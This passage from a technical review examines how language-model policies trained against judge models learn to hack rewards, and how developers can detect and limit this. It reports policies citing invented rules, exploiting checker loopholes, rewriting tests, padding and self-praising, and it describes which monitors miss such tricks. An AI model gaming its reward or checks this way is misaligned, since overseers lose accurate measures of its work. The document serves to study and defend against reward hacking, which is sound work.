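A gold judge can also become more lenient as the policy trains, which would hide a decline. Zhou saw this happen with a Gemma judge that was not used in training. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge gave top marks to a policy that had learned to cite invented rules. A falling gold score is therefore better evidence of a problem than a steady score is of its absence.

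A developer can test for drift by having people label answers from an early and a late checkpoint, then comparing the gold judge's error rates on the two sets. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Almost all the published error rates they found came from fixed sets of answers.

### Adding more judges

Mahmoud and colleagues counted credit as undeserved only if all three judges on their panel rejected it, so one judge's error could not cause a false alarm. They also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the individual judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. By this measure, three judges were no more accurate than one. Experts disagree with each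 other about as often, so a much higher score may not be possible. The answers came from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the panel stays accurate on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps against a judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel adds. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ between pairs of judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

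k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7 votes, and adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

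Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family (about 0.44) than between families (0.39), and the pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges and independent voters. Human labels were more independent, and ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 fully independent labels across three datasets.

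Kohli tested short classification and preference tasks, so the figures may not carry over to grading long answers against a rubric. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, but on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Zhou's results show the same weakness on answers from a trained policy. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers, even though all three judges had to approve an answer. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47%. A panel that grades with the training rubric also misses whatever the rubric omits, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did.

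The policy's own model may be an especially poor choice for the check. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested how well two models could separate working programs from faulty ones that had passed an incomplete set of tests. It used AUC, the chance that the judge rates a working program above a faulty one, where 0.5 is guessing. The models scored 0.62 and 0.64 on programs they had written themselves, and 0.89 and 0.79 on programs from a different, smaller model. The two sets of programs differed in other ways, so familiarity with its own errors may not explain why each model did worse on its own programs.

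### Hidden answer keys

When a judge model supplies the training reward, a developer can still set aside problems with known answers and have a program check the policy's answers to them. A persuasive but wrong answer is unlikely to pass this check. The policy also never trains on the results, so it has no opportunity to learn the program's weaknesses.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this design to date the start of hacking in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice. They measured the share of answers that used a known trick, such as a lone bracket, and that the judge accepted but were wrong according to the answer key. They recorded the onset of hacking when this share was at least 5 percentage points above its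 level at step 0 in two consecutive evaluations.

Comparing with step 0 keeps the judge's original mistakes from counting as hacking, and requiring two evaluations guards against chance. With 200 answers and a true rate of 5%, the measured rate would typically vary by about 1.5 points from one evaluation to the next. The rule only covers known tricks, so a developer should also track the total share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

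Lyu and colleagues checked the key itself by marking 200 responses by hand without seeing its verdicts. Their marks matched the key's on 195, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. They also found that policies exploited the judge only when training on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. A set of easy evaluation problems could therefore fail to reveal that a policy was exploiting the judge on hard ones.

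*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) describes a checker that did much worse. It was supposed to run tests on the policy's programs, but an audit found four defects. Two sets of tests never ran. Programs that passed more than half of their tests counted as fully correct, and a program could return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer. Each defect could only turn a failure into a pass. Fetanat recommends negative controls, which are known wrong answers that the checker should reject.

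The same study shows that a check is a poor test of whether training helped when the starting model already scores near the maximum. Fetanat gave saved answers from each trained model to several scorers and counted a problem as solved if a scorer accepted any of 32 attempts. In mathematics, the starting model solved 61–65% of problems, depending on the scorer, and the five scorers' estimates of each trained model's gain differed by at most 1.1 points. In programming, two language-model judges already gave the starting model 96.0% and 95.5%. Their estimates of the gains from training ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, and their rankings of the trained models differed.

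### Human audits

People are the best check on open-ended answers, but they are slow, and a small audit can't detect a small decline. If people mark 200 answers as good or bad and about half are good, the result is uncertain by roughly 7 points either way, more than twice the 3-point fall in the medical run.

Comparing answers in pairs makes better use of the same effort. A reviewer reads an earlier and a later answer to the same prompt, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. If reviewers prefer the earlier answer in 120 of 200 pairs, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. At five minutes a pair, reviewing all 200 takes about 17 hours.

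Each audit needs fresh examples, because a judge looks more accurate than it is when tested on labels that were used to tune it. Wahi describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small set of software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, it matched 51.9% of the time.

Reviewers can also be fooled. Zhou cites work by Wen and others (2025) in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who evaluated them. Reviewers need enough expertise and time to check claims, especially in fluent answers. They should also judge some answers without the rubric, since using it can lead them to overlook whatever it leaves out.

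### Costs and blind spots

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, costs 20 times as much per input token and 25 times as much per output token as gpt-4o-mini, the cheap judge. In the science run, the cheap judge did roughly 612,000 gradings over 600 training steps. The evaluation set had 703 prompts, some of which also appeared in training. Having the gold judge grade one answer to each prompt every 20 steps adds about 21,000 gradings. If every grading used the same number of tokens, these checks would cost about two-thirds as much as all the training rewards. The real share is probably lower because the evaluation rubrics are shorter.

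| Check | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, training judge | Very low | Any error of the judge that works on new prompts |
| One stronger judge | About 20 times the training judge per grading | Errors that both judges make, and changes in the gold judge's own bias |
| Panel of three strong judges | About three times one strong judge | Errors that leading models share, and omissions from a shared rubric |
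| Hidden answer key | Very low per answer, plus the work of auditing the key | Bad reasoning behind a right answer, and problems on tasks without a key |
| Human audit | Hours of skilled work each time | Small declines, and errors that persuade the reviewers |

For most projects, one strong judge and a hidden answer key are a better use of money than a large panel, because the judge and the key are less likely to make the same errors than the panel's members are. Agreement between two checks is more convincing when their errors differ. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's score and a separate HealthBench score, which used different prompts, rubrics and grader, peaked within 50 to 100 steps of each other.

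### A schedule of checks

No experiment has compared schedules, so the intervals here are a judgment based on how quickly policies deteriorated in the runs described above.

1. Before training, have every judge and checker score the starting policy's answers, along with some answers known to be wrong. This exposes broken checkers and judges whose scores have no room to rise. Have people label about 200 of the same answers, to provide error rates for later comparison.
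2. Every 20 steps, have the training judge and the gold judge grade answers to the same few hundred unseen prompts, and run the answer key on problems that have one. Include hard prompts. Gold scores peaked at around step 200 in both of Yang's untreated runs, and some judges' policies have collapsed within 170 steps, so a check every 100 steps might give only one reading before the damage. Save the policy each time so that training can return to an earlier version.
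3. Decide in advance what counts as an alarm. A reasonable rule is that the gold score is below its earlier level by more than its usual variation at two checks in a row, while the training judge's score is still rising. Without a rule, it is easy to dismiss each small fall as noise.
4. Every 100 steps or so, and whenever there is an alarm, have people compare earlier and later answers to fresh prompts without the rubric. This can reveal a decline that all the judges miss. It also tests whether the gold judge's errors have changed.
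5. Before choosing a final version, score the candidates with a judge and a set of prompts that have played no part in earlier decisions. Picking the best of 30 checkpoints by gold score is a mild form of optimisation against the gold judge, and it favours checkpoints that the gold judge happens to overrate.

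## Detecting the divergence from the training run itself

A gold judge is expensive to run, and a team that already trains against the strongest judge it can get has no better judge to check the scores with. Several methods instead look for signs of reward hacking in what the run itself produces, such as rollouts, token probabilities and the policy's internal activations. Researchers needed a trusted measure of quality to test these methods, but a developer can use most of them without one.

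### Comparing early and late rollouts

If few medical answers end with "feel free to ask" at step 50 and nearly all do at step 150, the judge may be rewarding the phrase. Someone who reads each step separately could miss this, because the phrase looks harmless in any one answer.

Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment with its planted biases, gave the comparison to a language model that can search training logs. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent gets the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate rubric scores or any information about the planted bias. It can sample rollouts, count phrases, and write and run Python programs. In a typical successful search, it samples answers from across the run, picks out a suspicious pattern and measures how common it is at different steps. It then narrows the search to the steps where the pattern became established.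 If the checks don't support any of its suspicions, it can finish without raising an alert.

The team compared the agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same model (Qwen3.5-plus). They also tested a simpler monitor that read three rollouts, including the reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time. The table shows when hacking began according to each method.

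| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code, same model | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 91 | No alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | No alert |

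The agent flagged all six runs, with errors totalling 120 steps. The format run accounts for 82 of those steps, but its reference onset is the least certain. If we count only the distance outside the range of onsets that different thresholds give, the agent's total error is 11 steps. The step-by-step monitor missed all three medical runs, even when the team also showed it the scores. When the team repeated the test on four of the runs, the monitor's onset estimates typically varied by about 160 steps, and the agent's by about 8.

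Claude Code also flagged every run, both with this model and with three Claude models, so detecting the hacking did not require a specialised agent. The specialised design mainly helped to date the hacking more accurately. With the same underlying model, its total error was 120 steps, compared with 198 for Claude Code.

These results don't measure the false alarm rate. The evaluation covered only runs with hacking, so a detector that always raised an alert would also have flagged six out of six. CHERRL's two runs without hacking, and its runs with no planted bias, could be used to test for false alarms. The agent also searched complete logs, including late steps where the behaviour had become obvious. During a live run it would have only the steps so far, and it might take much longer to raise an alert.

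The agent was less accurate at explaining the divergence than at dating its onset. In the run with the tone bias, it attributed the divergence to responses being padded with commentary. In the medical run with the lexical bias, it attributed the divergence to length, although it did cite the phrase "feel free" as evidence. A developer who acted on these explanations alone might penalise the wrong behaviour. The agent's search can also fail, as it did in an exploratory test with a different underlying model, where it compared only the first and last steps and dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116.

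The agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost roughly five cents. At that price, a developer could run the agent at every checkpoint and read the rollouts it cites.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues measure how differently the policy would answer if it could see the rubric, which normally only the judge reads. At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is

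Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric)]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote these answers with the rubric in view. Suppose ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it. Then Δ is −0.3, which means that seeing the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as likely on average.

As the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it, the gap between its answers with and without the rubric should close towards zero. A policy that exploits the judge can instead earn credit by mentioning a topic vaguely, while its rubric-guided answers are more likely to make the required point. The gap should then stop closing, or widen again, even as the training judge's score rises.

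In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score over training was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With gpt-4o-mini as the training judge, both peaks came partway through training, well before the training judge's own score peaked.

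Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with gpt-4o-mini on larger policies:

| Policy size | Step where the gap was closest to zero | Step with the panel's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 |

Step 400 was the last checkpoint of the largest policy's run, so the gap indicated a decline there that the panel's scores did not show. Choosing a checkpoint by either the gap or the training judge's score lowered the panel's score only slightly in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below the panel's best score, and the one chosen by the training judge's score was between 0.45% and 1.81% below it.

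The gap could also close because the rubric-guided answers got worse. To rule this out, the team had the panel grade the rubric-guided answers from the two gpt-4o-mini runs. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Growing answer length does not explain the pattern either. Medical answers became 4.1 times longer with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing, and 2.8 times longer with the strong judge, where it kept closing.

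The gap cannot show what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the end of training, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, mostly preferred the starting model's answers. A closing gap shows that the policy's answers are getting closer to those it would write if it could see the rubric, and those answers can share the rubric's faults. The signal also comes late, because a peak is visible only after training has passed it.

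### Changing the form and keeping the content

If an answer owes its score to headings and bullet points, the score should fall when someone removes them and leaves the content alone. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into a detector. For each answer, they generate five versions with a different layout and the same content, and five with the same layout but paraphrased or condensed content. The judge scores them all. If F is the average drop in score from changing the layout and C is the average drop from changing the content, the test statistic is

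G = F / (F + C)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The detector flags an answer when G is above 0.6. In one published example of a good answer, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was 0.35. In an example of gaming, where the judge gave 8.2 out of 10 and people gave 5.1, F was 0.31 and C was −0.12. The formula then gives 1.63, outside its intended range of 0 to 1. The verdict is still right, but the ratio becomes unreliable when the rewritten content scores higher than the original.

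Software checks that each rewrite is close in meaning to the original and that each text implies the other. When layout changes failed these checks, the false positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. The content changes are less precise because a paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so C may understate how much the judge responds to content.

Akter and colleagues tested the detector on 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, trained on four tasks using scores from GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B. On 1,200 human-labelled cases, they report 74.2% precision (the share of alarms that were right) and 78.6% recall (the share of real cases that the detector caught). These figures are identical to the results for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Better estimates of overall performance are probably the average across all eight, about 72% precision and 76% recall,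 and the 71.7% and 75.2% from a separate analysis in the same paper.

The figures are also for three detectors combined: the stress test, a check for right answers with invalid reasoning, and a measure of the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. The paper describes the system as needing no further human labels after calibration, but tracking that correlation requires people to rate new answers. Removing the stress test lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, so much of the system's performance came from the other two detectors.

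The stress test misses most exploits that do not depend on layout. On its own, it caught 14% of confident false claims, 12% of flattering agreement and 18% of invented citations. The correlation tracker caught between 67% and 71% of each. The persuasive wrong arithmetic in Zhou's experiment and the invented rules in Liu's would probably pass the stress test for the same reason. A developer could write a version of the test that deletes self-praise, but would first have to suspect that self-praise was an exploit.

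Even the full system flags 6.2% of honest answers, so one flagged answer is weak evidence. A rise in the share of flagged answers since the start of training is a more useful signal. In the experiments, each run had ten checkpoints, and the system raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline.

### How early the reasoning earns the reward

Exploiting a flaw in the reward is often easier than doing the task. A policy that exploits one may write a long, plausible reasoning trace but need little of it to get its reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for this by cutting the trace off at several points, forcing the policy to answer immediately and recording the average reward at each point. They plot the reward against the share of the trace used and call the area under the curve the TRACE score.

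Suppose a policy that solves a problem honestly earns no reward until it has written 80% of its reasoning, and full reward after that. Its score is 0.2. A policy that copies a leaked answer can earn full reward from the start, for a score of 1. The threshold for suspicion is the policy's average score before training, which assumes it was not yet hacking.

Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and policies learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. The reasoning trace gave a monitor little sign of this, but when the policies were forced to answer early, their answers were already negative.

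On mathematics problems with leaked answers, the truncation test reached an F1 of nearly 1, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces reached about 0.7. In programming, the test reached 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. Because the test set included honest answers, these scores account for false alarms, unlike the results for CHERRL's detection agent.

Trace length and KL divergence, which developers often plot already, moved in much the same way whether or not the policy was hacking, but the TRACE score separated the two cases. The score also helped to identify an unknown loophole. When the team sorted answers into two groups by score and prompted a language model to find what distinguished them, the model identified the problem ID.

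The loopholes were all in prompts or rule-based checkers, so the experiments do not show how well the test works with a judge model. The test suits open-ended tasks less well, because a policy may be able to write a good essay with no reasoning first, and the judge would then reward an early answer that exploits nothing. It would also take more compute, because the judge would have to score every forced answer. With ten stopping points and five answers at each, the judge would score 50 answers per trace.

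The test doesn't work if a policy stops writing out its reasoning, because there is nothing to cut short. This happened with one 1.5-billion-parameter policy that could pass its programming tasks by including the word "else". A policy can also get a high score without hacking if it keeps reasoning long after it has found the answer, and one that was already exploiting the task before training sets the threshold too high. Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating on questions known to be free of loopholes.

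### Activations and weight updates

A team that runs its own policy can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wrote 80 pairs of sentences on everyday subjects. The two sentences in each pair were as alike as possible, except that one involved an illegitimate shortcut. Using 60 of the pairs, they calculated a shortcut direction:

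d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the list of activations for the shortcut sentence and h⁻ is the list for its partner. A rollout's shortcut score is the dot product of its activations and d. The shortcut sentence scored higher than its partner in all 20 held-out pairs.

They then trained two models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. The average shortcut score rose as the models began to cheat, and stayed level in runs where they weren't allowed to rewrite the tests. A randomly chosen hacking rollout had a 97% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen honest one. When rollouts were scored on directions for wordiness, formality and coding style instead, the chance was only 51–57%, where guessing would give 50%. The shortcut direction hardly changed during training, so a developer could calculate it once at the start.

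Their runs also show why monitoring has to continue after early signs fade. In the first ten steps, both models often tried to rewrite the tests, but failed because their solutions could not pass the new tests either. The attempts became rarer, then returned from about step 25 with tests that any solution would pass, and dominated the rest of training.

No judge model was involved, though, and rewriting the tests is conspicuous enough that a program could find it by searching the code. A policy that has gradually drifted into padding or flattery may have activations much like those of an honest one, and nobody has shown that a shortcut direction would pick it out. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate the probability of hacking while the model is still writing, but its hacking models learned from examples of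 hacking, not from training against a judge. A monitor may also lose accuracy as the policy changes, so *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) rechecks its monitor's sensitivity after training.

Weight updates can provide a signal using only saved checkpoints, with no new text. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the starting weights from the current ones and finds the main direction of the change in each part of the network. It then compares the directions at two checkpoints, where a similarity of 1 means the direction has not changed. The idea is that steady learning continues in one direction, while learning to exploit a loophole requires a different kind of change.

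Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with and without leaked answers. Between steps 20 and 80, the similarity averaged about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacked run, with values below 0.1 in some layers. But the hacking policy was already earning close to the maximum reward by about step 50, so a comparison at step 80 confirms the problem too late to give a warning. They describe the study as preliminary and do not give a threshold for raising an alarm. A harmless change, such as a new mix of prompts, might also change the direction.

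### Disagreement among judges

Reward models trained on different samples of the same preference data should agree on answers that resemble the data and disagree more on answers that don't. If their disagreement rises during the run, the policy may be producing answers that they cannot score reliably.

The direct evidence for this is weak. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy against the average score of three small reward models, from three different starting points. The average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and their measure of damage from hacking was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8. The two rise together, but with only three pairs this would happen by chance one time in six. They describe the link between disagreement and hacking within each run only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". Their damage measure is also unstable.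 It compares the proxy reward with accuracy after dividing each by its starting value, and in one run the difference reached minus three million, probably because a starting value was close to zero.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a more basic limit. Suppose three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three judges may overrate it by 3. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

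In their model, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u. For J judges whose individual errors are independent and equally variable,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) × Var(u)

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

The first formula leaves out the shared variance. Three judges with no shared error and an individual variance of 3 have an expected disagreement of 2, and their average has an error variance of 1. If the judges instead have a shared variance of 4 and an individual variance of 0.3, their expected disagreement is only 0.2, but the error variance is 4.1. The second set of judges agree more but are much less reliable, and training will push the policy towards the errors they all share. Although high disagreement is a reason to look more closely, low disagreement is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate, especially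 given how strongly the errors of leading models were correlated in Kohli's study.

### Access, cost and evidence

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent | Saved rollouts, scores and rubrics | About five cents per run | Six hacked runs with planted judge biases, no clean runs |
| Self-internalization gap | Token probabilities and rubrics | 3,000 sampled answers per check, no judge calls | Six runs with judge models, one per configuration |
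| Stress test | The training judge and a way to rewrite answers | Ten rewrites and extra gradings per answer | 1,200 human-labelled cases, mostly as part of a larger system |
| Truncated reasoning | The policy, its traces and the reward | Several new answers at each stopping point, each needing a score | Planted loopholes in mathematics and programming, no judge model |
| Shortcut direction | The policy's activations | Very low | Two small models that could rewrite their tests |
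| Weight-update direction | Saved weights | Very low | One small model with leaked answers |
| Judge disagreement | Several reward models | One extra grading per additional model | Inconclusive, with a proven blind spot |

Akter and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons of detection methods. On their 1,200 cases, disagreement among reward models reached an F1 of 0.687, a probe of the policy's activations reached 0.651, and their full system reached 0.734. The full system had the advantage of human ratings, and a detector based on answer length alone reached 0.534, so none of the methods was far ahead.

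For a run with rubrics and a frozen judge, the best-supported choice is to track the self-internalization gap and have a log-reading agent examine the rollouts at each check. The gap can be used to decide when to stop, and the agent can point to the behaviour that changed. Stress tests are worth adding if the agent's evidence is about layout, and the truncation test suits tasks with short, checkable answers. The activation and weight signals take little enough compute to be worth recording, but the evidence does not yet justify stopping a run because of them.

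Developers still need people to compare answers without the rubric even when no detector raises an alarm, because a policy can follow a poor rubric faithfully without triggering any detector. When a detector raises an alarm, developers should confirm it with a gold judge or human readers. Adding the detector's output to the reward is riskier, because the policy could then learn to avoid detection while still exploiting the judge.

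## Ways to limit over-optimisation

A developer who finds a policy exploiting its judge can either update the judge as the policy changes or keep it frozen and change how training uses its scores. Updating is more work, so the choice depends partly on whether freezing the judge causes the problem.

### Whether freezing is the cause

On one argument, developers have to keep the judge up to date because it learned from answers that earlier models wrote. As training moves the policy away from answers of that kind, the judge becomes less reliable on the new ones, and the policy exploits the growing errors.

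A judge can also make errors that drift did not cause. The judge that accepted a lone colon as a correct answer would have done so before training began, and freezing it kept that error in place for the whole run. An update can correct old errors as well as new ones, provided it brings in information about which answers the judge has overrated.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares a frozen judge with an updated one. The judge has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer. In each step of the updated version, the policy first learns from the judge's scores. A rule-based checker then picks out one of the policy's right answers, and another model rewrites it to reach a wrong result. The judge is then trained to score the original above the rewrite. The checker suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. On a test set,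 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right, although it missed 204 other right answers.

With the frozen judge, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated judge, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The table shows two policies' average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
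|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen judge | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Updated judge | 58.0 | 42.7 |

These are averages of the published scores on each test. The paper gives an average of 38.9 for Qwen with the frozen judge, which does not match its own test scores, but the policy collapsed by either figure.

Updating the judge clearly prevented the collapse, but it barely beat the rule-based checker, which needs no judge. The method depends on reference answers, so it works where developers need a judge least. The experiment also doesn't show how the updates helped. The incorrect examples used to train the judge were rewritten solutions, not the policy's own exploits, and the judge's accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% throughout. Perhaps the repeated small changes kept any one exploit from working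 for long.

### Correcting for drift with old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a way to update a judge without new labels. They argue that updating is needed because a judge too simple to match human preferences exactly can fit the starting policy's answers as well as possible and still fit the current policy's answers poorly, even with unlimited data from the starting policy. Similarly, the straight line that best fits the left end of a curve differs from the one that best fits the right end, and collecting more points on the left does not change that.

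Their correction gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now. If people once compared answers a and b to prompt x, the weight of that comparison when the judge retrains is

w = (π(a|x) × π(b|x)) / (π₀(a|x) × π₀(b|x))

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write a and twice as likely to write b, the comparison counts six times as much. If it is half as likely to write each of them, the comparison counts a quarter as much. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

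Training can make whole answers far more or less probable, and a few huge weights would then dominate the rest. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments. With that power, a comparison that became a million times as likely would count only about 1.4% more than before. They limited the weights further by mixing the old and new probabilities, so the correction was very gentle.

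Retraining the judge improved results in a test on summarising. A reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the original labels and later compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. Across three runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the policy's summaries won an average of 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary training and 73.6% after training with two rounds of judge retraining. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 or 4 points.

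Retraining the judge was not the only change. After each round, the team also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. A separate set of single runs shows how much each change contributed:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge, ordinary KL penalty | 59.6% |
| Frozen judge, with a reset of the optimiser and PPO's extra model | 60.0% |
| Frozen judge, KL penalty measured from a newer policy | 67.5% |
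| Judge retrained once | 68.6% |
| Judge retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the KL penalty gave about two-thirds of the total gain with the judge still frozen. This change let the policy move further from the answers the judge was trained on, yet its summaries improved, which complicates the argument from drift. The original penalty had evidently stopped the policy from moving further while the frozen judge's scores were still useful. Tuning the strength of the ordinary penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

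Reweighting can only change the emphasis among answers that people have already compared, a limit that the experiments did not reach. If the policy finds a trick that appears in none of those answers, no set of weights will train the judge to reject it.

### A frozen judge that held up

A frozen judge does not always fail. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a frozen judge of 26 billion parameters that never saw the reference answers. They work for FuturixAI, which built the judge. It reads a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers ask the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and average the results to remove any preference for one position. They then adjust the probability p:

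r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. The values of a and b were chosen using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models so that the judge would be calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 would be correct about 80% of the time.

Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% reached by training on the answer key. A policy that received random rewards reached only 72.8%, so the training procedure alone does not explain the gain.

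The gap stayed flat, which matters because a rising gap would have shown that the policy was learning to earn undeserved credit. A constant gap does not affect GRPO's updates.

The special judge may not explain this result, however. The team also tested an ordinary judge with the same underlying model, the same averaging over option orders and the same kind of adjustment. It was less well calibrated on the policy's answers, undervaluing them by 0.09 to 0.13 on average, but the policy trained on it still reached 75.5% without any reported hacking. Both judges were about 15 times larger than the policy, which may have mattered more. The runs were also short, ending at step 100, and used only one seed each. The policy trained on Cooper's frozen judge collapsed later, at around step 120, though the two experiments used different batch sizes.

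The judge scored answers too generously on harder problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the starting model usually failed, the judge's average probability that an answer was correct was 0.28, while true accuracy was 0.17. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9–10%, so the policy was not learning to exploit the judge's errors. But the policy gained only 1.9 points on MATH-500, compared with 3.1 points when trained with the answer key.

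### Updates without trusted labels

A judge that changes throughout training can still be unreliable. In Zhou's experiment on persuasive mathematics, one model served as both policy and judge, so the judge changed in every round. Its approval rate rose by more than 20 points, but accuracy did not rise.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for a judge to learn from its own scores. The paper's method, SAVE, trains the judge to predict the average score for each prompt. It labels rollouts scoring well above that prediction as good and those scoring well below it as bad, discards the unclear cases, and trains the judge to push the two groups' scores further apart. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of judging, using rollouts from a 4-billion-parameter policy.

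| Update | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| More training on old human-style preference data | 76.4% |
| Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored rollouts | 76.1% |
| Splitting rollouts at the group's average score | 68.6% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts fails when both are equally good, because the judge learns to exaggerate an irrelevant difference between them. Splitting rollouts at the average score did much worse. Even SAVE gained only 1.3 points, and its labels still come from the judge, so it has no obvious way to detect that the judge overrates a whole class of answers.

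The same study also weakens the case for updating the judge during the run. A policy trained alongside the changing SAVE judge won 53.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers that adjusts for length. A new policy trained with the finished judge, kept frozen, won 54.2%. With a smaller policy, the figures were 17.9% and 20.2%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the judge's better quality rather than from updating it while the policy trained.

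Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining the judge on machine-made labels can do harm. They tested an earlier method that uses such labels for the policy's new outputs, and it did worse than a frozen judge in three of four comparisons.

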